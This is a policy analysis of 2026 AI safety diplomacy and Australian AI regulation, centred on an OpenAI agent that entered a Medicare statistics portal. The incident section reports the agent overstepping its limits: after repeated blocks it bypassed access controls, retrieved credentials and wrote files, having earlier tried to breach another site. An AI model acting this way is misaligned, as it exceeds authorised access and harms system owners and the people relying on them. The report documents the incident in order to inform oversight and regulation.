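The list identifies gaps in the leaders' statement. Requiring a licence before development would cover training and internal use, which happen before a pre-release test. Excluding a company from the market would add the penalty that the statement lacks, and a country without an AI industry can impose it. That country would lose access to the excluded models, though, and a small market acting alone might lose more than the company did. Criminal liability would be harder for Australia or Norway to enforce because the executives live in other countries.

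Aguirre's demand for a guarantee is the weakest part of his position. The UN panel's findings suggest that nobody can yet guarantee that a frontier agent is controllable, so a strict licensing authority would have to refuse every application. The institute may want that, but it would in effect be a ban, which the governments that signed the statement had not agreed to.

The institute's direct response to the statement was warmer. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), its policy director, Mark Brakel, called the proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer to admit inspectors "excellent first steps". He mainly feared that governments would reward companies for cooperating by shielding them from lawsuits. He also wanted countries to invest in ways to verify how AI hardware is used, so that a later agreement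 could include both the United States and China. This research takes years, and middle powers can fund it without permission from either country.

Brakel and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, both wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect made a similar request on 24 September in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The leaders' statement does not mention recursive self-improvement. This is its largest omission if Amodei was right that AI's help in building its successors had caused the recent acceleration. The omission is understandable, because limiting AI research inside companies would limit how fast AI develops, and the signatories had agreed only on safeguards.

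In his concession about the United States and China, Støre treated the statement as a beginning, which answers part of the criticism. The strength of that answer depends on what the signatories did next.

### From New York to Paris, Bridgetown and Manchester

Four initiatives in November took up parts of the statement, but none is known to have created a legal duty to test a model or report an incident.

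| Initiative | Date | Substance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris commitments | 9 November | Testing of the most powerful models; warnings about serious incidents | Pledge by governments, researchers and companies |
| British-Norwegian statement | 12 November | Joint work on testing and oversight | Expressly non-binding |
| UN summit in Barbados | 23 November | Human-centred, well-governed AI; fairer sharing of benefits | Summit message |
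| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | British proposal for 2027 |

The Paris commitments came closest to what the leaders had asked of companies. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland, other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to check the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings when something serious goes wrong. In September, by contrast, the signatories had made requests of companies that were not party to the statement. Stubb took part in Paris by video.

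A company that breaks a public pledge risks embarrassment and gives legislators an argument for a law. Those risks can be enough to hold a company to its promise when keeping it is easy. Keeping it is harder when a test finds a problem a week before a major release and a competitor has just launched its own model. A pledge leaves the decision with the company even then, and the word "mandatory" in the leaders' statement would have changed that.

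Three days later, Norway's digital minister and Britain's AI minister signed a letter of intent aboard a British aircraft carrier in Oslo, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Britain has more experience of testing, and AI Norway, a national hub for responsible AI, will seek closer cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute on evaluating models and assessing the risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing power, defence and international governance.

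The letter is not binding, but the two countries aim to follow it with a more specific memorandum. It could still have considerable practical value, because Norway would gain access to evaluators it would otherwise have to train. This would be a small version of the "trusted evaluation" that the leaders wanted for every region, and other signatories could copy the arrangement without waiting for a new institution.

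The UN's Special Summit on AI Safety met on 23 November in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was the need for human-centric, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September statement, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. Finland had an interest in seeing its own influence on the summit. The message the ministry reported is closest to the leaders' line about not widening the gap between countries. That aim is important, but it does not bring an institution with thresholds much closer.

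Burnham's proposal could have the widest membership. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The leaders' September statement also included disclosure and independent checks, but it left out self-improvement.

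Choosing the G20 addresses the statement's main weakness, because all six of the major absentees are members. However, G20 declarations are not legally binding, and because the group works by consensus, the United States could block a text or insist on a weak one. Trump had objected to a global scheme for AI but accepted voluntary promises from American companies and spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. He might therefore accept a compact built on voluntary disclosure, but probably not one with an inspectorate.

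Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, *Business Quarter* reported in December. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Waiting for international principles makes it less likely that British rules will clash with a later agreement, but it lets the most reluctant G20 member delay rules that Britain could pass by itself. Albanese, by contrast, had promised national legislation by the end of 2026, while the international talks continued.

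## The AI agent that entered an Australian government website

On the evening of 23 September in New York (24 September in Australia), Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The incident gave Albanese a domestic example to support the AI safeguards he had been asking for all week.

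### What the agent did

OpenAI trains its models partly by giving them research questions like those a customer might ask, which they are supposed to answer from published statistics. On 18 June, one question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model had trouble finding the figures, and Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer". It was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to parts of the portal, according to the official transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026).

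Once inside, the model ran commands and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (details such as passwords that give access to a system). It also examined source code and wrote files to the server. OpenAI said the model was looking for the spending figures throughout.

Neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive statistics and there was no sign of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. He said investigations were continuing with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

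OpenAI's account changed during September. At first it publicly acknowledged only that the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, as Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out, while Albanese said the model had also written files. OpenAI had already told Services Australia in a private email on 10 September that the model had created a small test file. In the same email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by 28 September it acknowledged that the model had retrieved some.

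The change may simply reflect further investigation. But credentials can give an intruder access to other systems, so a government that relied on the first report could have underestimated the danger. Incident reporting rules therefore need to require updates as well as a prompt first notice.

OpenAI also disclosed activity at three other Australian bodies:

| Body | What happened, by OpenAI's account |
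|---|---|
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | A model used a public crime-mapping tool and obtained configuration data, logs and website metadata, but no individual's crime records. |
| Victorian Department of Health | Agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. It is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. Separate attempts to bypass access controls failed. |

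The agent tried and failed to get past access controls on the institute's site shortly before the Medicare intrusion, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because it had already tried this on another government site, the intrusion is harder to dismiss as a single odd mistake.

### What went wrong with the safeguards

The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had nevertheless connected it to the live internet, where its mistakes could affect other people's computers.

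Pre-deployment testing, which the leaders' statement had called for two days earlier, might not have prevented this. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so a rule that only required testing before release would not have covered it. To prevent a similar case, a rule would have to apply to training and internal use.

The intrusion was closer to loss of control than to misuse, because nobody had asked the model to break in. But it was a mild case, because the model was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set, though by means OpenAI had not authorised. The UN's scientific panel had warned that agents might form their own goals or hide what they had done, but the published accounts of the intrusion describe neither.

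OpenAI has since added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. These measures don't depend on solving alignment, because a model that cannot reach a government server cannot break into it. However, models will probably get less practice on the live web, where customers want them to work.

Monitoring is harder because there are so many runs to check. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it began reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident, and that review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even if an automated monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false alarms for every billion runs. People would have to check those alarms or trust another AI model to do it. The number of runs helps explain why OpenAI missed the intrusion for almost two months, but it is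 also a reason to restrict what an experimental model can reach.

### How the news reached the Prime Minister

Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Together with Albanese's account, they show that the news travelled slowly. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event |
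|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the Medicare portal. It is still 18 June in the United States. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia mailbox. |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cyber security team finds the email in a daily check and starts to assess it. |
| 14 September | The team begins to verify the weakness and alerts other technology executives in the agency. |
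| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness. Services Australia reports the notification to ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre. |
| About 18 September | Services Australia informs Gallagher. |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office. |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public. |

OpenAI's email came just under 83 days after the intrusion. News reports often give the delay as 84 days, counting from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI apparently did not notice the intrusion for about 54 days, then had a record of the incident for another 29 days before telling Services Australia.

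A law requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours of recording the incident would have shortened only the second delay. Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did but still almost two months after the intrusion. Shortening the first delay would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia.

OpenAI also chose an unsuitable channel. It wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's instructions for such tip-offs, *Report a cyber security system risk*, direct anyone reporting a cyber-attack to a form on ASD's website instead. The agency also asks people not to test or try to access its systems. OpenAI in effect reported the flaw as an outside researcher would, although its own model had already exploited it.

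Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained this choice to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that staff had seen the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon conceded that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate. His explanation is plausible, since security researchers routinely report flaws to technical staff. But it suggests that OpenAI had no settled procedure for telling a government that its model had broken into one of that government's systems.

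The Australian side was also slow. Nobody watched the mailbox around the clock, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, the bodies best placed to recognise what had happened, learned of the email nine days after it arrived. Services Australia had good reason to check the claim first, because anyone can write to a public mailbox. However, OpenAI had stated in the email that its model had got into the server, and the agency could have warned both bodies while it checked.

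### The question about timing

Albanese said he and his office had learned of the incident "on the weekend", the same weekend *Insiders* broadcast his interview with Speers. It is unclear whether he knew about it during the interview. If he did, he had a reason not to mention it yet, since by his account nobody was sure what had happened.

At the press conference, a journalist asked Albanese why he was revealing the incident now. The journalist asked whether he had wanted to speak to Altman first, or whether people might suspect him of using the incident to strengthen his case for controls on AI while the United States and China were resisting them. Albanese replied that the timing "was about ascertaining the facts". He had already said that ASD had worked very quickly and that the government was informing the public as soon as it could.

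The question was fair, since Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before and was to meet Xi the next day, and Albanese was about to address the General Assembly. Still, the documents mostly support his answer. His office had known for about five days, while investigators were still establishing what the agent had done. If he had wanted the greatest political effect, he could have announced the incident alongside the leaders' statement, before Trump spoke.

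The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, a motive he did not mention in his reply. That worry was a reason to hurry rather than wait for a convenient moment, but it means the state of the investigation was probably not the only influence on the date.

The incident gave Albanese a better argument for safeguards than for cooperation between the United States and China. An American company's model had entered a government website in Australia, an American ally, and China had no known part in it. OpenAI could restrict its models' internet access or call the right official in Canberra without agreement from Washington or Beijing. Competition may have made OpenAI less careful, but neither its apology nor Albanese's statement contains evidence of that.

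The delay points to a practical problem for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on the next day. The US government cannot warn China about an intrusion that an American company has not noticed or has kept to itself. The channel would work much better if both countries first required their own companies to monitor their models and report incidents promptly.

### OpenAI's response

Albanese called Altman on the day of the announcement to express Australia's "extreme concern". He told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. The same day, Altman and other executives asked the UN Security Council for better disclosure of incidents.

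OpenAI apologised publicly the following week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have handled its response better. It called the intrusion "a new kind of cyber incident". The intrusion did begin in a new way, but telling a system's owner promptly about a break-in is a long-standing obligation in cyber security.

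The company also promised its own task force in Australia, separate from the government's, that would draw on local expertise. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), it would support government work with credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. If the credits are for OpenAI's own products, as seems likely, they will help Australia find weaknesses in its systems but also make it more dependent on OpenAI.

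Albanese's tone softened after the apology. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that he called OpenAI "very constructive and open" in its dealings with the government since the breach became public. OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to attend a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, but both appeared before the parliamentary committee five days later. Kwon said that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately and had a system for intervening at once if it found agents capable of unauthorised actions. Outsiders will find it hard to check these promises about OpenAI's internal conduct until the next incident.

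### The taskforce and its recommendations

Albanese announced a government taskforce at the same press conference. His own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), led it, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on five subjects:

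- what incidents and weaknesses organisations must report, to whom, and above what threshold
- how government agencies share information and escalate an incident
- what AI companies must disclose, and how they must cooperate during an incident
- whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties are enough to deter such incidents
- how departments can protect their networks against AI.

The second subject covers the government's own nine-day delay. But Services Australia, which had been slow to pass on the warning, took part in the review and so was helping to assess how well the system worked. The department also linked the review to Australia's work on common international standards for incident reporting, one of the aims in the leaders' statement.

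By 29 September, before the taskforce finished, the government had started moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. It had also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the one most relevant to OpenAI's delay, which was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The article's headline overstates this. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations created no new duty to report and set no start date. Ministers did say on the same day that they planned to punish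 companies that failed to notify the government rapidly, which would require legislation.

The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". The public cannot check this, and the known facts only partly support it. The Institute of Health and Welfare's controls kept the agent out, but the published timeline does not show that Services Australia noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email.

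Albanese called the direct implications of the incident "minor" but insisted that it was serious because the next one might do more damage. Both judgements seem right. The agent appears to have harmed no one, and it got in while looking for statistics on skin medicines. A system holding patient records might have been better protected, but nobody should rely on an agent's harmless purpose to limit the damage.

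### Whether anyone broke the law

In September Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. The Queenslander reported that five days later the government still intended to pursue charges if it could, but had not worked out who was legally responsible.

Hacking offences generally require a person who intended to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff set a research question, and the company says none of them meant the model to break in. A court cannot convict the model, because it is not a person. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge, or find an offence that covers recklessness or neglect.

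Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution anyway. When reporters asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The taskforce suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared the problem to a loaded gun, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

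Such an offence would depend on what precautions OpenAI's staff took rather than on what they intended. A court might ask whether it was reasonable to give an experimental model with fewer safeguards access to the live internet, and whether the company should have monitored it more closely. Prosecutors would also have to prove harm, which could be difficult here because the agent mainly read files and wrote a few of its own.

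Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, thought AI companies had shown "a bit of a disregard" for existing rules, including cyber security frameworks that clearly applied to their work. If she is right, Australia could deter some of this conduct without creating new offences by enforcing the laws it already has, although that may be harder because OpenAI's developers and computers are mostly overseas.

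## Australia's own AI standards

Albanese announced new AI rules more than two months before Australians heard about the Medicare intrusion, but those rules mainly concerned electricity, water and copyright. The safety duties for frontier AI companies came later, partly because of the intrusion. By early December the government had described what its law should contain, but there is no sign that it had introduced a bill or released a draft.

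### The speech at the University of Sydney

Albanese announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI" on 15 July 2026 in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at his old university. Until then Australia had relied on general laws and voluntary guidance, including ethics principles from 2019 and a safety standard from 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government had also published a list of expectations for large data centres in March. Albanese wanted to turn these expectations into a single mandatory framework because sites, power and water involve federal, state and local governments.

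His demands on data centres were the most specific part of the speech. The next generation of large centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- build renewable generation and "firming", meaning batteries or other sources that cover gaps in sun and wind
- use as little water as they can and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need.

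The second demand, that each centre be a "net-generator", would be harder to meet if generation had to match use every hour rather than over a year. Solar farms produce about a quarter of their full capacity on average, so a centre that draws 30 megawatts all year would need roughly 120 megawatts of panels to break even annually. Under an annual balance, coal and gas plants could supply the centre at night, when the panels produce nothing. An hourly balance would require a great deal of storage. Albanese's reference to firming suggests that he wanted more than an annual balance, but he did not specify a period.

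He said much less about frontier AI models. He mentioned extremist propaganda and the risks that chatbots pose to children, but not loss of control, pre-deployment testing or incident reporting. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal four weeks earlier, and nobody in his government knew. The media release that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton issued under the same title did list keeping Australians safe as one of the framework's aims.

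Albanese also told Australians in July that no government could "press pause" on AI, and that Australia might lose the investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every possible risk. His later appeal for safeguards without a slowdown was consistent with this position.

The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* argued that the standards should also cover AI systems themselves, particularly those used in government decisions, health, justice and defence. This was a fair criticism of the July plan, because a data centre could meet every rule on power and water while its tenant trained a dangerous model there.

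### How safety entered the plan

In August Albanese took the plan to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the leaders of the states and territories. They endorsed mandatory standards for data centres. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* noted that the federal government also intended to set conditions "associated with delivering AI training", though the law firm could not tell what this meant.

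A consultation paper in September proposed rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more, along with safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting, according to the consultant Mark Neely (*Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026).

The 30-megawatt threshold is a reasonable first way to identify data centres that might train frontier models. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 30-megawatt centre could run about 21,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about four and a half months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. But better training methods, or training spread over several smaller sites, could keep a developer below 30 megawatts at any one site. A threshold based on electricity is therefore better suited to protecting the grid than to deciding which models need safety checks.

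On 10 November Albanese announced safety duties that would follow the company rather than the building. They would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia, and a new regulator would enforce them. Of the six duties that EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counted, those with the clearest bearing on September's events would require a company to:

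- allow independent evaluation of its models
- maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", when a model acts against its developer's intentions.

In their statement, the leaders asked for tests before release. The reference to all stages of development is an improvement because it could cover experimental models like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

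*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the government defines frontier AI as whichever models are the most advanced at the time. This definition will not become obsolete as models improve, but it could exclude older models that are still dangerous. A model that can break into a hospital's network this year will still be able to do so after newer models overtake it, but its developer's legal duties might have lapsed by then. A definition that lists dangerous abilities would be harder to write but would avoid this problem.

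The government had not said how large the penalties would be. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the rapid review of the Medicare intrusion also recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious" failures to comply, and that ministers accepted this along with the review's other recommendations.

Setting the penalties will be difficult because the government often learns of an incident only from the company responsible. A company that discovers an incident late can report it and pay a fine for the delay, or stay silent and risk a larger fine if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, silence is cheaper on average unless the fine for concealment is more than ten times the fine for delay. A heavy penalty for late reports could therefore discourage companies from reporting at all. The law would need a much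 heavier penalty for concealment, and probably protection for employees who come forward.

### The bodies involved

Albanese created the Office of AI inside his own department on the day of his speech. It coordinates the design of the standards across the government. Its second job, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, is to "unlock AI training in Australia". The same officials are therefore writing rules for companies they hope to attract. That may help them write rules that companies can follow, but it is also a reason to give enforcement to a separate regulator, as Albanese proposed in November.

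The Australian AI Safety Institute provides technical advice. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by Ayres and Charlton, lists its tasks as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says the institute also advises existing regulators, which remain responsible for harms in their own fields. None of these functions includes the power to make a developer hand over a model. The institute can test a released model as any customer can, but it needs the company's cooperation to see one in training.

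Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave the best case for the institute in a speech about setting it up. Regulators are used to dealing with ordinary consumer harms, he argued, but frontier AI requires governments to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence", because by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of the technology. This argument justifies giving the institute more than an advisory role, since an institute that can only watch and report would help little if a government had to act before there was proof.

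The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament set up in August, can question witnesses and make recommendations but cannot make rules. Its members come from both major parties. On 12 October they sent Albanese their early advice in a letter, and three of their proposals concerned frontier companies and security:

- independent experts should work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents
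- security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia
- the government should immediately review how it protects its stores of data.

The first proposal closely resembles the employee-like access that Amodei had suggested a month earlier. OpenAI's Kwon told the committee that his company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare intrusion, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have opposed the idea, having just apologised for reporting late, but Kwon's support still helps the government because it weakens any later claim that such a duty is unworkable.

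The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported a claim that the government had interfered politically by vetting the letter before publication. One senator was worried about the inquiry's independence. Even so, the recommendations on company safety were stronger than anything in Albanese's July speech.

The committee published its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that these included a safety regulator and payment for copyright holders. Albanese had announced his regulator two weeks earlier, so the committee was endorsing government policy on that point.

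### Where the legislation stood in December

In his July speech, Albanese said he aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament "early next year", meaning early 2027. After National Cabinet met in August, he repeated that the federal government would legislate "early next year", according to the Prime Minister's transcript. Both statements conflict with an end-of-2026 deadline that has circulated. EconoTimes reported that, as of 10 November, the government still had no date for introducing the legislation. On 25 November, Neely again gave early 2027 as the plan.

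The government was therefore not behind its own schedule, but Australia had no binding rules on frontier AI when Albanese urged other countries to act in September. The table compares his July position with what the government and the committee had proposed by early December.

| Subject | July speech | Proposals by early December | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Rules on location, power and water | Coverage from 30 megawatts | Final coverage; period for balancing energy |
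| Copyright | Artists control the use and price of their work | The committee supports payment | Whether developers must ask first, and who pays |
| Frontier AI models | No specific duties | Independent evaluation, security controls, risk management and incident notification | Exact definition; reporting deadline; choice of evaluators |
| Enforcement | A simpler process for verifying compliance | A regulator with financial penalties | Size of the penalties; powers to inspect |

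Several other measures are easy to mistake for the standards. On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would set safeguards for automated decisions by government agencies (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government had also released draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take steps against foreseeable harm. In July, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, had presented the duty of care as one of several ways to protect the public. According to the legal scholar Henry Fraser (2026), the other priorities included workplace safety and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what each customer pays.

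The next AI obligation to take effect was more modest. From 10 December, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely points out that organisations are not exempt just because a person reviews the program's output. The rule could help someone whose bank uses software to assess loans, but it does not make frontier models easier to control.

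### Investment and productivity

Albanese presented regulation as a way to attract investment. He argued that Australia can set the terms before companies build because AI needs land and energy, and Australia has plenty of both. Austrade promised investors clearer expectations, faster approvals and simpler compliance checks in its official pitch, *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*.

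The claim is plausible for data centres. An investor who must negotiate separately with a state, a council and a power company may well prefer one strict national rule to several vague ones. The claim is less convincing for frontier safety, because a strict evaluation could delay a product, and the developer can train the same model in another country.

Albanese gave no productivity forecast in his speech. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over ten years, but stressed that this was uncertain. That averages roughly 0.4 per cent a year, which is worthwhile but would not transform the economy. The estimate predates the AI agents of 2026 and may be too low. But productivity gains come mostly from businesses using AI, which they can do with models trained overseas, so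 the forecast alone doesn't justify building more data centres.

Building data centres and developing AI are also different goals. Local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee in October that the government should build domestic capability instead of relying solely on American companies to train their models in Australia. They wanted it to buy from Australian firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). Albanese shared their general aim and had said in July that Australia could be "much more than a data warehouse" for foreign products. The joint committee later backed reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. This would help Australian researchers and start-ups but would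 not by itself produce a competitor to OpenAI.

### The dispute over copyright

In July, Albanese spoke most firmly about copyright. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including over the price, and that "anything less, is theft". He did not explain how the law would guarantee that control. Gilbert + Tobin, a Sydney law firm, described copyright reform as unresolved.

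By September Albanese had not ruled out a system in which creators could opt out. Such a system is hard to reconcile with his speech. A novelist can name a price or refuse if developers must ask first, but under an opt-out, one who has never heard of the register receives nothing. Opting out may also come too late, because developers cannot easily remove a book from a model already trained on it. An opt-out could come closer to the July promise if the law also guaranteed payment to everyone who stayed in.

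The opposition was at least as protective of creators. Senator Jonno Duniam, the Liberal deputy chair of the joint committee, said copyright holders needed both compensation and control over their material. The committee noted that overseas developers were already training models on Australian work without paying for it.

Copyright rules also affect safety policy. Australian copyright law mainly governs copying that takes place in Australia, so a developer may be able to avoid a strict rule by training elsewhere. If it does, Australian artists still go unpaid, and security agencies lose the early access that the committee wanted to make a condition of local training. The government may be tempted to relax copyright to bring the training onshore, but it would then gain influence over safety at the expense of writers and musicians. A collective licence, under which developers pay into a common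 fund that creators share, would be a fairer compromise, though musicians and journalists might dislike losing control over their own prices.

### Objections from politicians and researchers

The opposition attacked the July plan for coming too late and doing too much. In The Nightly's *News and politics* (2026), it said that the Office of AI was "three years too late", that Albanese wanted "more bureaucracy", and that red tape would leave Australia behind. A party could consistently want earlier action and lighter rules, but in these criticisms the opposition did not say which of the proposed rules it would drop. Albanese replied in general terms, telling the ABC's *7.30* program in *Television interview* that the choice was between letting AI take its course "without any control or regulation" and shaping the change. That overstates the choice, since Australia already had privacy, consumer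 and criminal laws that applied to AI.

On the eve of the speech, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported a prediction from inside Albanese's Labor Party that the plan would fail.

Labor has no majority in the Senate, so it will probably need the votes of either the Greens or the opposition to pass its bill. The Greens usually favour tighter rules on large companies, while the opposition's July remarks suggest it would ask for lighter ones. The final duties may therefore depend on which of them the government negotiates with.

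Researchers complained instead that politicians were too easy on the companies. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote after Kwon's appearance that it was disappointing the joint committee had not asked "a few harder questions". *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes Walsh's own appearance two weeks later, when Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions beforehand. Duniam had a point about timing, but the exchange also supported Walsh's concern. A parliamentary committee should not depend on a volunteer to work out what to ask a company whose model has broken into a government website. Permanent technical staff, perhaps lent by the AI Safety Institute, would help.

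The duties the government announced in November are its best answer to the researchers and go well beyond the July speech. Their strength as an answer depends on whether the bill gives the regulator its own experts and the right to see unreleased models.

### What the law can require of models built abroad

In April, months before the Medicare intrusion became public, the Australian Financial Review commentary *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (2026) argued that Australian regulators should vet frontier models before release and compel their developers to disclose information. The obstacle is jurisdiction, because Australian inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco without permission, even though Australia's Parliament can pass a law that covers conduct overseas.

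Australia has the most direct control over AI training within its borders. It can refuse to approve a data centre, inspect one that is already running, or require early access to models as a condition of using it. These powers apply only in Australia, so a company could train its most dangerous model in Texas and use its Australian site for something else.

Australia could influence more companies by setting conditions on access to its customers. The November duties would apply to frontier companies "operating in Australia", so the government could require a company to have its models evaluated before selling them to Australians, wherever it trained them. The regulator could accept a report from a trusted overseas evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and ask for more testing only where Australia had a particular concern. That would save money and spare companies from taking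 different tests in every country.

The bill needs to define "operating" carefully. OpenAI sells services to Australians, so the duties would presumably apply to it, even for experimental models it never sells. If the bill covered only products sold in Australia, it would not cover the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The bill could close this gap by also requiring companies to report any incident that affects an Australian system, whatever model caused it.

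Open models are the hardest to regulate. A Chinese company with no office or paying customers in Australia can publish a model's weights, and anyone in Australia can download them. The regulator could act against Australian businesses that host or use the model, but it could do little to make the developer test it before release. A strict law could even put companies that submit to evaluation at a disadvantage to those that publish without it. Albanese's standards could make American companies more careful about what their agents do in Australia, but he would still need the cooperation he had asked of Beijing to deal with open Chinese models.

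## How much influence middle powers have

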